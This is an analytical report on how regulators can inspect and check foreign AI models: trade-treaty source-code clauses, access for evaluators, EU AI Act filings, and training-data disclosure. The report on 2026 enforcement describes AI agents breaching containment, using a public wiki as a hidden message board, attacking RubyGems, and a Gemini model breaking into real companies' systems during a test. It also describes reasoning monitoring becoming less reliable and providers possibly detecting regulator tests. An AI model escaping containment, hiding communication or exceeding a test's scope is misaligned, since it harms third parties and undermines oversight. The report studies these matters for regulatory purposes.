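The USMCA is in force, but its future is uncertain. On 1 July 2026, the US declined to extend it, which triggered annual reviews (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal's 'shortcomings'*). A trade compliance association's tracker found no legally effective change to the digital trade chapter as of 18 October (ICPA, 2026, *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*). Canada and Mexico were still pressing for renewal in November (Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*). In early December, the US trade representative thought the three countries might reach an interim deal at the G20 summit (EconoTimes, 2026, *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20*).

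The CPTPP is also in force. PECC (2025), a Pacific network for economic cooperation, called for a comprehensive review of the treaty's digital provisions, partly because AI has changed so much since negotiators wrote them.

The source-code clause probably doesn't bind Malaysia yet. The Malaysian agreement takes effect 60 days after both sides certify that they have completed their legal procedures. The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had promised to consult members of parliament before any decision on ratification. Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026) reported in late November that tariff talks would continue into the first quarter of 2027. Malaysia wanted a total rate of no more than 19%, while the US had mentioned a range of 18% to 25%.

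Indonesia's agreement takes effect 90 days after the same exchange of notices. In October, the national news agency, Antara News, still called it "proposed" in *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026). The US is still making these deals, most recently with Thailand, as the White House (2026) announced in a joint statement on 17 November. Even before ratification, a government bargaining over tariffs has good reason not to pass a law that would break the agreement.

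### Inspecting every model before sale

A Canadian law that barred language models from sale until officials had read their source code would be almost exactly what the first paragraph of Article 19.16 prohibits for US and Mexican models. The second paragraph allows a specific "inspection" or "examination", but that exception would be a weak justification for the law. If reading each model's code counted as a specific inspection, any general requirement could pass as a series of inspections, and the word "specific" would mean very little.

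Canada would have a better case if it singled out one unreleased model for a stated reason, such as reports that it had broken out of a test environment. The second paragraph doesn't require the product to be on sale already. But nobody can be sure how a dispute panel would decide, since ICPA has found no completed panel report on any part of the digital trade chapter.

The CPTPP would prohibit applying the same law to mass-market software from another member, but could allow the law if it covered only models that help run the power grid. A public chatbot surely counts as mass-market software, though a model that a company sells only to a few vetted customers probably doesn't.

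The Malaysian and Indonesian agreements would also prohibit the law, and a government couldn't easily avoid this by asking companies to promise access. Both texts forbid the partner country to "enforce any undertaking" that requires access as a condition of doing business. A regulator might therefore be unable to hold a provider to a promise to open its code in return for market entry.

A test that uses only the model's answers is much safer legally. The tester sees neither the code nor the algorithm, so Article 19.16 doesn't prevent Canada from requiring every provider to supply a test account before launch. Canada would have to treat foreign and domestic models alike, because Article 19.4 forbids less favourable treatment of foreign digital products. Article 19.12 also prevents Canada from making providers run their models on computers in the country as a condition of doing business there.

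The reciprocal agreements also complicate testing before sale. Malaysia and Indonesia agree to admit US goods that meet US or international standards without further conformity assessment, and to remove duplicative testing. These provisions cover goods, so they probably do not apply to a model that customers reach over the internet, but they might apply to a medical device that contains one. CCIA considers such provisions "particularly relevant" to AI-enabled technologies, and the US could well take the same view.

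### A demand in one investigation

Suppose a hospital's chatbot, built on a US model, tells several patients to take dangerous doses of a drug. The health regulator opens a case and orders the provider to show it the code of the filter that should have blocked those answers. The USMCA and both reciprocal agreements allow this order if the regulator protects the code from unauthorised disclosure.

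A careful regulator would name the case in its order, ask only for the relevant code, and state who will read it and where. The treaty texts let it require a company to make the code available "to the regulatory body", which could be a problem if the people able to read the code work at a university. It would be wise to appoint them formally and bind them to secrecy before they see it.

The CPTPP lacks this exception, but the order may be lawful even for a model from another member country. The ban applies only to conditions for import, distribution, sale or use, and a single order backed by a fine isn't obviously such a condition. If the penalty for refusing is removal from the market, however, the company can argue that access has become a condition of sale.

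### Whether the clauses cover weights and training data

An assessor usually wants more than code. Much of the program that runs a language model consists of instructions for doing arithmetic with the weights, which are stored in a separate file. If someone replaces that file with one containing different weights of the same shape, the same program runs a different model.

The USMCA doesn't define source code, but it defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem or obtaining a result. A provider could argue that this definition covers a model's weights. Running a model is a sequence of steps, and a computer can't carry out the step "multiply the input by θ" without the value of the weight θ.

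Article 19.16 protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code". Training produces the weights after the code is written, and they don't appear in it. The narrower reading, which excludes the weights, therefore fits the words better, although a panel that gave more importance to the clause's purpose might say that it makes little sense to protect the program and leave out the most valuable part of the product.

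The chapter's wording fits training data even less well, because data are material used in training, not a set of steps. However, the programs that collect and filter the data are source code. ICPA says the chapter doesn't expressly address weights or training data. It says companies or governments may seek a side letter to settle the matter, but it has found no proposed text.

If the narrower reading is right, Canada could require an inspection of every model's weights before sale without breaching Article 19.16. But weights are useless without a program that specifies how to combine them, so officials would need either some of the provider's code or a way to run the model with the provider's own tools. Carrying out the inspection might therefore breach the article even if the text of the law did not.

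The reciprocal agreements give providers much more protection here. Weights are surely "a particular technology" or "proprietary knowledge", and unpublished training data and methods probably are too. Yet the exception for investigations mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it. Read literally, the Malaysian agreement lets a regulator demand the code in an investigation but gives it no express right to demand the weights, so the weights are better protected than the code. Malaysia could argue that an order in one case isn't a condition of doing business, or rely on its exceptions for critical infrastructure and financial prudence. Indonesia could use only the first argument.

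The better legal argument may not decide the outcome. If the US thinks Malaysia has broken the agreement, it can act under US law, and the text leaves it free to impose additional tariffs. A Malaysian official who wants to inspect a model's weights would have to consider whether the demand might lead to tariffs on the country's exports. Such pressure can work even between countries that have a dispute process. Canada agreed to drop its digital services tax during trade negotiations with the US in June 2025 and repealed it the following March, although no panel had ruled on it.

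### Forced transfer and routine oversight

Software companies support these clauses because they fear that a government which can demand code from every seller can pass it to a domestic competitor, and that every extra copy could be stolen. BSA, a software industry group, asks governments not to require source code as a condition of market access, and says this protects against malicious actors. It also accepts that regulators need access in some cases. CCIA calls the practice that the clauses prevent "forced technology transfer". The case for secrecy is stronger for weights than for most code, because anyone who copies the weights has most of the product.

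Public Citizen (2025) objects that Article 19.16 limits governments' ability to require access to code and algorithms just as the harms of AI systems are becoming more apparent. It told the US trade representative that keeping such rules in enforceable agreements could have "disastrous effects" on regulating technology companies. In *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review*, it complains that the industry wants to strengthen the rules on source code and use existing ones to challenge laws that serve the public interest. These critics think the exception for investigations doesn't solve the problem, because a regulator needs some suspicion to open a case and may have little chance of forming one if it can't inspect the code or algorithms.

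Routine inspection might catch the kind of cheating found in Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. A model provider could likewise recognise a regulator's account and send the regulator's questions to a safer version of the model. Reading the code that distributes requests might reveal this even if the answers alone did not.

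For most other questions about a model, reading the code would help less than the critics hope, because the regulator would still have to test the model. The clauses do more to hinder checks on filters, logging and security, which rely largely on ordinary software. Routine inspection of those parts at the provider's offices, with no copies leaving the building, would be a reasonable compromise, but the USMCA makes no allowance for it because its protection covers access to code as well as transfer.

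### The disputes of 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute relies on agreements with companies, so it did not have to argue about what a treaty allowed. This looked like the better arrangement in early 2026, when the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, while EU bodies could not.

In June, the US government temporarily banned foreign access to Anthropic's latest models, which showed how quickly such an arrangement could stop working. Euronews reported that ENISA got access to Mythos 5 only in September, three months after selected partners.

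Britain then had to wait as well, because Anthropic did not give the UK institute its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic said it was also working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have the model.

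On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first, and justified the policy by saying, "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic appeared to have complied, although this was a request, not a formal order like the one in June.

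The White House reportedly reversed its position within three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story, cites a report in the Telegraph on 11 October. According to the Telegraph, US developers could again give the institute early access to their models without coming into conflict with the administration. The reported reversal doesn't require them to do so. Representatives for President Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

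### Access to use and access to evaluate

The official's explanation makes most sense if the worry was about how the model would be used. The first government to get a model that can find security flaws can repair its own systems before anyone else has the same tool. A cybersecurity agency such as ENISA therefore has a reason to want Mythos 5 even if it doesn't plan to assess the model's safety.

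An agency with access to use a model can run it on its own work, for example to search a hospital's software for flaws. It may have the same filters and limits as any other customer, and the provider may close its account if it tries to defeat them. An agency with access to evaluate a model is allowed to attack the model itself, knows which version it has, and can run enough tests to reach a conclusion. To test for dangerous abilities, it may also need a version with weaker filters. Readers can't tell from news that an agency has "gained access" how much of this access it has.

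The two kinds of access are hard to separate, because an evaluator who has a capable hacking model with weaker filters also has a capable hacking tool. A home government that wants to keep the tool from foreigners will therefore be tempted to keep out foreign evaluators too, even those from close allies whose findings would help it. As a compromise, a foreign institute could send its questions to the provider and receive the results without controlling the model, but it would then have to trust the provider to run the tests properly.

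### What a voluntary arrangement leaves out

Companies have often voluntarily let the UK institute test models before release, when the EU's legal powers are weakest. This is a considerable advantage because faults are easier to fix before millions of people start using a model. But the institute has no right to receive a model by a particular date, and the company can release it while the testers are still waiting. The institute also can't insist on a particular version, or on more time when the first tests find something unexpected.

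A provider that dislikes an institute's report can be slower to share its next model without formally refusing. Even if no company does this, the possibility may make testers more cautious about what they publish. The lack of a test doesn't by itself keep a model off the market, so a British hospital could buy a model that the institute asked for but never received.

A written agreement would solve some of these problems. It could set a notice period before each release, identify the version testers will get, and let them publish their findings without the company's approval. Whether a court would enforce those promises depends on their wording, and a provider is unlikely to accept heavy penalties for breaking a voluntary commitment. The agreement also couldn't exempt the provider from its own government's orders.

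A legal duty doesn't solve that last problem either. If Washington forbids Anthropic to share a model and Brussels requires it to, the company has to disobey one of them, and it may well obey the government that can reach its offices and staff. But the duty lets the Commission respond by restricting sales, so the provider loses from the delay too. A country without such a law can use its own purchases in a similar way, for example by forbidding public bodies to buy a model until national testers have had it for thirty days. The USMCA's digital chapter and the source-code clauses with Malaysia and Indonesia exempt procurement, so they leave room for such a rule.

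## Requiring documents and checking them

Documents are usually the first and cheapest evidence a regulator gets from a foreign provider. They also cover matters that testing the model can't reveal, such as how the company guards its weights or what its staff did after an incident. But the company under assessment wrote them, so a regulator has to treat them as claims and check the ones that matter.

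### What each document contains

Annex XI of the AI Act lists the documentation a provider must keep ready for the authorities, and Annex XII lists what it must give to firms that build products on its model. The Code of Practice is a voluntary text from July 2025 that providers can sign to show how they comply with the Act. It adds a standard form and, for the most advanced models, two longer safety documents.

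| Document | Main reader | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | AI Office, on request | Architecture and number of parameters; training methods and reasons for the main design choices; type, origin, amount and selection of data; computing power and energy use. For systemic-risk models, also test methods and results, and attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Information for firms that build on the model (Annex XII) | Those firms | Intended tasks and permitted uses; input and output formats; maximum input size; tools needed to connect the model; type and origin of data |
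| Model Documentation Form (Code of Practice) | Depends on the entry | The contents of both annexes in one form, with the recipients of each entry marked |
| Safety and security framework (Code) | AI Office | The provider's standing policy: levels of risk, what it will do at each level, who decides |
| Model report (Code) | AI Office | How the provider applied that policy to one model, with test results and its reasons for releasing the model |
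| Serious incident report | AI Office | What happened, what harm followed, what the provider is doing about it |
| System card | The public | The provider's own choice of test results, known faults and safeguards |

A firm that builds on the model learns much less than the AI Office can. Annex XII doesn't mention computing power, design reasons or test results, so the supplier of a hospital's chatbot may know how to connect the model without knowing how often it failed the provider's tests. The supplier can still help a regulator by reporting where the model's performance on real work differs from the provider's description.

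The standard form mainly helps officials compare providers. When two providers fill it in, an official can quickly see that one has described its data sources in detail and the other has written only "publicly available sources". A provider that hasn't signed the Code may answer in its own format, which makes its omissions harder to spot.

System cards are the easiest of these documents to get, and regulators outside the EU may have little else. Providers often disclose real weaknesses in them. But the AI Act doesn't prescribe what goes into a card, so if a card contains no bad results, the provider may have found no problem, not looked for one or left it out. A regulator that also has the confidential model report should compare the two and ask about every difference.

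### Reading a filing claim by claim

Much of the text in these documents is too vague to be wrong. Almost any company could truthfully say, "We test our models extensively before release." The reader's first job is to rewrite such a sentence so that a record could show it is false, and then ask for that record. The sentences in this table are invented but typical.

| Sentence in the filing | Checkable claim | Record to request | Independent comparison |
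|---|---|---|---|
| "We test our models extensively for cyber risk." | A named team ran a named set of tasks on the release version before the release date | Task list, dated logs, version label, answers | The regulator's own tests; another institute's results |
| "Our test environments are secure." | No model under test could reach the internet except through listed connections | Network rules; a list of every breach | Reports from outside organisations that a model attacked |
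| "We monitor use for abuse." | Software checks a stated share of requests, and staff review the flagged ones within a stated time | Staffing records; a sample of flagged cases | Complaints; published cases of misuse |

A provider may have no records to support some of its claims. For example, if it promised to review flagged requests within a day but never measured how long reviews took, the regulator should treat the promise as an intention and give it no weight as evidence of a safeguard.

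Records are too long to read in full, so the regulator has to sample them. Under the Code, a model report should include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five is enough to show what a test looks like but not to check its score. Suppose the provider has graded a share *p* of the answers wrongly. The chance that a random sample of *n* answers contains none of the errors is about

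(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 10%, a sample of five misses every error 59% of the time, while a sample of thirty does so about 4% of the time. This works only if the sample is random. The provider can first file a numbered list of all its test runs, and the regulator can then pick which numbers to check, so that the company cannot choose the answers that look best.

The next step is to compare filings with one another. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from a law firm's blog, advises companies to make sure that their technical documentation, information for other firms, copyright policy and data summary are complete, up to date and "internally consistent". Lawyers for companies that follow this advice will have removed most contradictions before the regulator reads the filings, so evidence from people who didn't help to prepare them is worth more. The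 European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes three confidential channels for such evidence: a complaint tool, a channel for firms that build on providers' models, and a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, which an engineer could use to report that a test never took place.

Finally, the regulator should list what is missing and ask the provider to explain each gap. The provider may not have done the work, may have done it without keeping a record, may have a record and refuse to hand it over, or may think the question doesn't apply to its model. Annex XI requires some entries only "where applicable", which makes it tempting to claim that a question doesn't apply. The regulator needs to know the reason for each gap so that it can arrange a new test if none was done, or formally demand a result that the provider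 is withholding.

### Refusals in the GPT-6 Astra system card

A scoring rule in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows why the underlying record matters. Astra is trained to refuse dangerous requests, so it may decline a task in a test of what it can do. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI counted those refusals as successes. In effect, the company assumed that the model could have done the tasks it refused.

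Suppose a test has *n* tasks, of which the model solves *s* and refuses *r*. There are three obvious ways to compute its score:

- refusals count as failures: *s* / *n*
- refusals are left out: *s* / (*n* − *r*)
- refusals count as successes: (*s* + *r*) / *n*

With invented figures for a model and its successor, each given 100 tasks, the choice changes the result a great deal.

| | Older model | Newer model |
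|---|---|---|
| Solved | 40 | 55 |
| Refused | 25 | 5 |
| Tried and failed | 35 | 40 |
| Score if refusals count as failures | 40% | 55% |
| Score if refusals are left out | 53% | 58% |
| Score if refusals count as successes | 65% | 60% |

OpenAI's rule is the more cautious one for a single model. If somebody finds a way around the refusals, a score of 40% would understate what the older model can do for them. If the company had promised stricter safeguards above 50%, OpenAI's rule would trigger them and the first rule would not. The higher score is still not a guaranteed maximum, since the model may also be able to do some of the tasks it failed.

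The rule is much less suitable for comparing models. The newer model in the table solved 15 more tasks than the older one but scored five points lower because it refused fewer. A reader who saw only the last row would conclude that the newer model was slightly less dangerous. A model that refused every task would score 100%, and evaluators would learn nothing about its abilities.

A regulator can ask OpenAI for the number of tasks solved, refused and failed in each test, and calculate the score under all three rules. If the scores all fall on the same side of the threshold, the regulator doesn't need to decide which rule is right. If they don't, it should ask for the refused tasks to be rerun on a version of the model that refuses less.

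The same card contains a claim that is harder to check. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning, the working it produces before answering, had become harder and less reliable. The company released the model anyway, relied mainly on its alignment (roughly, its tendency to behave as its developers intend), and said it would not accept any further decline in monitoring. To hold OpenAI to that, a regulator would need to know how the company measures the reliability of its monitoring, what Astra and its predecessor scored, and who can stop a release if the next model scores lower. Without scores, OpenAI and the regulator could later disagree about whether monitoring had declined further.

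### The EU's first information requests

The AI Office's first formal requests, dated 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the Office, thought the title somewhat understated their contents. The Office asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their extra duties.

The questions fell into two groups. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, that the safety questions covered:

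- how companies protect their models, physically and online, against theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor a model's use after release

The other group of requests, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and transparency. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright. A Commission spokesman said the recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

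The Commission didn't name the companies that received the requests. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, cites a report that they were mainly companies not yet in informal talks with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind the summer's best-known incidents, were in such talks, so they may have received fewer formal questions in August than some of their smaller competitors. That would be a reasonable use of a small staff if the informal answers were good.

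In September, the Commission gained reasons to doubt that they were. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. Regnier said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures the company plans to take.

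On 11 September, researchers described a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. A week later, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a security test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had found information online and guessed login details that it believed were within the scope of the test.

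The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic came after the AI Office had found their voluntary documents insufficient, as Euronews reported. The Office hasn't published its reasons, but the new questions give a fair idea of what was missing. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it asked the companies about:

- all instances in which a model had breached containment
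- whether any of them had affected the EU
- what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security

A company that volunteers an accurate report on one escape can still leave out the others. But it can be fined for an incomplete answer to a formal request for "all instances". The question about the EU is also relevant to the dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing.

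The scientific panel contributed some of the questions in the two requests. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 experts, most of them academics, who serve for two years in a personal capacity and sign declarations of confidentiality. Before the panel contributed its questions, Virkkunen called a special meeting with the experts on 9 October to discuss loss of control over models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the experts warned that leading companies had inadequate security and safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported.

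The panel can also act without waiting for the AI Office to consult it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority can send the Office a formal alert about a model, and an information request needs the support of a third of the members (20 people). An alert can prompt an evaluation and can also lead the Commission to classify the model as a systemic risk. This power is useful if the AI Office is too busy or too friendly with a provider, though the panel's members have other jobs.

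By early December, the companies had replied, but no findings were public. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would let the Commission focus on what the companies should have foreseen, but it would still have to deal with the Act's exemption for research.

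It is too early to say whether the requests worked. Two US companies replied within about two months, which is quick for requests made under a new law. The European Commission's AI Office still has to check those replies and the other companies' answers. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If 30 companies each sent 500 pages, each of those 40 people would have to read 375 pages before comparing anything with a log or a test. The Office will have to choose a few claims from each company and check them thoroughly.

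### How much providers publish

A regulator without powers like the EU's depends mostly on what companies choose to publish. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, is the most detailed measure of what they disclose. Its 100 yes-or-no questions cover what went into the model (data, labour, computing power), the model itself (its properties, tests and safeguards), and what happens after release (distribution, use and effects). A company gets one point for each question on which it discloses enough.

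| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| Above 60 | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66 |
| 30 to 50 | Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 |
| Below 30 | Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 |

The average fell from 58 in the previous edition to 41. Part of the fall may come from changes to the questions and the group of companies, so the drop does not show that every provider became more secretive by that amount.

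The three companies at the top of the index sell mainly to other businesses, which suggests that customers who insist on documentation can get it. But none of them makes the models that worry the AI Office most. Among the companies that do, even Anthropic disclosed less than half of the information the index covers.

The scores measure disclosure, not safety. A company can earn a point by admitting that it does something badly, and the index doesn't check whether the company's statements are true. It also counts only public information, so a provider with a low score may have told a regulator much more in confidence. The points a low-scoring company missed are best used as a list of questions to ask it. OpenAI scored 35, so a buyer or a small country's regulator could write to it about the other 65 items.

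### Who defines the terms

A provider can answer every question and still determine much of the result, because it often defines the terms. Martino Lena argues that the Code of Practice specifies at which steps companies should disclose something but lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Some parts of the Code require companies to give reasons, for instance for the level of risk they accept, but companies also have wide discretion over what counts as a good reason. A company can therefore comply while revealing little, and a regulator may be checking it against its own standard.

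Such a choice can easily pass for a technical detail, as it does in the Astra card. Counting refusals as successes is a decision about whether it is worse to overstate a model's abilities or to miss them, but the card doesn't describe it as one. Martino Lena thinks more or better evaluators wouldn't solve this if they still had to grade the model by the provider's criteria.

The proposed remedy is a public taxonomy that the AI Office would own. It would list the points in a model's life that require a judgement science alone can't settle, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. At each point, the provider would state its decision and the principle behind it. The Office wouldn't prescribe the decision, but it could compare providers and ask why one regularly differs from the rest.

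Suppose the taxonomy had an entry for "treatment of refusals in capability tests". OpenAI would write "counted as successes", and a competitor might write "counted as failures". An official would immediately know that the two companies' scores aren't comparable. Today, the official has to search a long document for the rule, and the company may not have written it down.

This would be a real improvement for little extra work, but it has limits. The Office can list only the choices it knows about, and companies make new ones with every new kind of test. A company's lawyers could also fill in each entry with a sentence that commits the company to nothing. And a disclosed choice may still be a bad one. If a provider accepts a level of risk that the public would reject, the regulator has to say so, which requires a standard of its own.

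Regulators have some reason to hesitate before setting fixed standards. Tests go out of date quickly, and a rule requiring a particular test could soon make companies run one that every model passes. For many choices, the regulator can avoid this problem by asking for results under more than one definition. This works well for refusals, where the regulator needs only the counts. It doesn't work for questions such as how much risk of a serious accident is acceptable, which a government has to answer for itself.

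### The case for confidentiality

Besides commercial and legal worries, providers have safety reasons not to publish everything they file. A full description of a filter shows attackers what it detects. Test questions lose their value once they are public, and questions about biological weapons could themselves be dangerous.

As with the weights, these reasons count for less when only a regulator sees the material. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes that the Commission's procedural rules, in force since 10 August 2026, also cover the protection of confidential information. A provider may still worry about leaks, especially if it must file the same documents with twenty governments. A small regulator could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive records at the provider's offices or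 on a screen the provider controls, and keeping only its notes.

Confidentiality also has a drawback for the regulator, because fewer people can spot a mistake. Outside researchers can point out an odd score in a public system card, but they can't check a confidential model report. The regulator can recover some of this scrutiny by requiring a public version in which the provider marks and explains each deletion. A provider can easily justify removing a pathogen's name, but needs a much better reason to remove an entire test result.

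Companies also argue that secrecy makes them more candid, and they are partly right. OpenAI didn't have to tell the public that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become less reliable. If a regulator punished that admission and ignored a competitor that had never measured the problem, both companies would learn to put less in writing. The regulator would do better to ask the competitor whether its monitoring has also become less reliable, and to treat the lack of a measurement as the more serious fault.

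## Finding out what a model was trained on

Many of a regulator's questions about a foreign model depend on its training data, and the companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed very little about theirs. A copyright authority may want to know whether a provider copied a publisher's novels. A data protection authority will ask whether it collected posts about people's illnesses from a patients' forum. Training mostly on English text can make a model worse at advising Estonian patients, and training on detailed papers about growing dangerous viruses can give it abilities that concern biosecurity officials. A regulator that relies on test scores also needs to know whether the test questions were in the training data.

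A rightsholder without evidence of what a model was trained on may not get a ruling on the law. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice on a case that the publisher Like Company had brought against Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot. Szpunar considered the Hungarian court's two questions about training language models inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. The opinion, which doesn't bind the Court, still discusses the law on training, including whether EU copyright can cover training outside the Union.

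### What the EU's public summary has to list

The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of a model's training content, even if the model is free and open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. The summary must cover all stages of training and be published by the day the model enters the EU market. A provider that later trains the model on more data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

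| Source of data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| All sources together | Types of content, languages, latest collection date, and size within one of three bands. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens (pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion |
| Free public datasets | The name of each "large" one, meaning more than 3% of all the public data used for that medium, and a general description of the rest |
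| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether the provider has such licences, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already public, otherwise a general description |
| The provider's own web crawling | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, collection period, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower |
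| User data | Whether the provider used it, and from which services |
| Data generated by AI | The models that generated it, by name if they are on the market |
| Processing | Steps to respect opt-outs from text and data mining and to remove illegal content |

The 3% rule lets a provider avoid naming a collection that matters a great deal to its owners, because even a large library is small compared with the web. In a hypothetical case, a provider that used public text datasets totalling 10 trillion tokens would have to name only those above 300 billion. If one of them was a pirated collection of 200,000 books, at roughly 100,000 tokens each, it would contain 20 billion tokens, and the provider could describe it in general terms.

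The 10% rule seems to be based on the number of domains. A provider that crawled 20 million would list two million, and a local newspaper could easily be among the 18 million left out. The rule applies only to pages that the provider crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. If it took the same pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, it needs to name only the archive.

### What the summary leaves open

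Even an honest summary doesn't let a novelist find out whether the provider used a particular book. The Commission deliberately left out individual works, because the Act requires only a summary and protects trade secrets. For websites below the cut-off, the Commission only recommends that providers answer rightsholders who ask. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the provider used a specific work.

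In its FAQ, the European Commission says it expects the training-data summary to help rightsholders judge how far a provider met the conditions for lawful text and data mining, which EU law allows unless the owner has reserved the right. To judge this, a publisher would need to know which of its pages the provider copied and when, but the summary doesn't include that information.

In the template, providers describe how they removed illegal content, but this doesn't cover legal material such as a lawfully published paper on a dangerous virus. They also describe the languages in the data without giving each one's share, so an assessor can't tell whether Estonian made up 1% of the text or 0.001%. No entry covers test questions. The size ranges are so broad that a provider with 11 trillion tokens of text ticks the same box as one with 100 trillion. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far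 Enough* criticizes the AI Office for settling for broad ranges instead of the exact figures on size and composition that the group had proposed.

The mandatory entries also exclude text that a chatbot looks up while answering. Szpunar thought Google's chatbot had presumably used Like Company's articles this way, so a complete training summary would not have helped with the part of the dispute he considered relevant. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that data transparency rules often fall short of their aims, partly because policymakers have paid too little attention to research on effective disclosure.

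### How providers have filled it in

Few providers published a summary early. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four summaries in a January 2026 search, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office could enforce the duty.

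On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. The lab, the Dublin research group behind the January search, also found that most providers cited Common Crawl without saying which version they had used. The archive is released in dated versions, so nobody can look up which pages these providers took.

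The AI Accountability Lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and lists 46 models that the lab thinks should have one but don't. Small open projects such as France's Pleias and Switzerland's Apertus have the best grades. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The grading method has 242 possible items and counts optional entries as compulsory, so a low grade doesn't prove a breach of the Act. The grades also don't show whether providers told the truth.

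A regulator can still get something out of a vague summary by reading it closely. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for which the lab gave a C+ and a D+, has several entries worth a letter to the company:

- Where the template asks for domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals".
- On licences with rightsholders, OpenAI ticked neither "Yes" nor "No" but a third box, "Other", which the template doesn't have.
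- OpenAI dates its crawling from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed.
- It denies using people's exchanges with "the AI model", then adds under the next question that it may train on ChatGPT and Codex interactions.

The last two may have innocent explanations. The date could be when the oldest pages were written, and "the AI model" could mean Astra itself, which had no customers before its release. The missing domain names are harder to excuse, because the template plainly asks for them.

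### Membership inference

If a provider won't disclose its training data, a regulator can look for traces of the data in the model's behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and it usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than similar text it wasn't trained on. Researchers measure the prediction error as a number called the loss, and membership inference uses the difference in loss to estimate whether a given text was in the training set.

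A low loss alone proves little, because models also predict clichés and standard contracts easily. The best methods correct for this by training many similar models, called reference models, some with the text and some without it. If ℓ is the loss of the model under investigation on the text, the tester computes the ratio

Λ = *p*(ℓ | text included) / *p*(ℓ | text left out)

using the losses of the reference models to estimate both probabilities. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the provider used the text.

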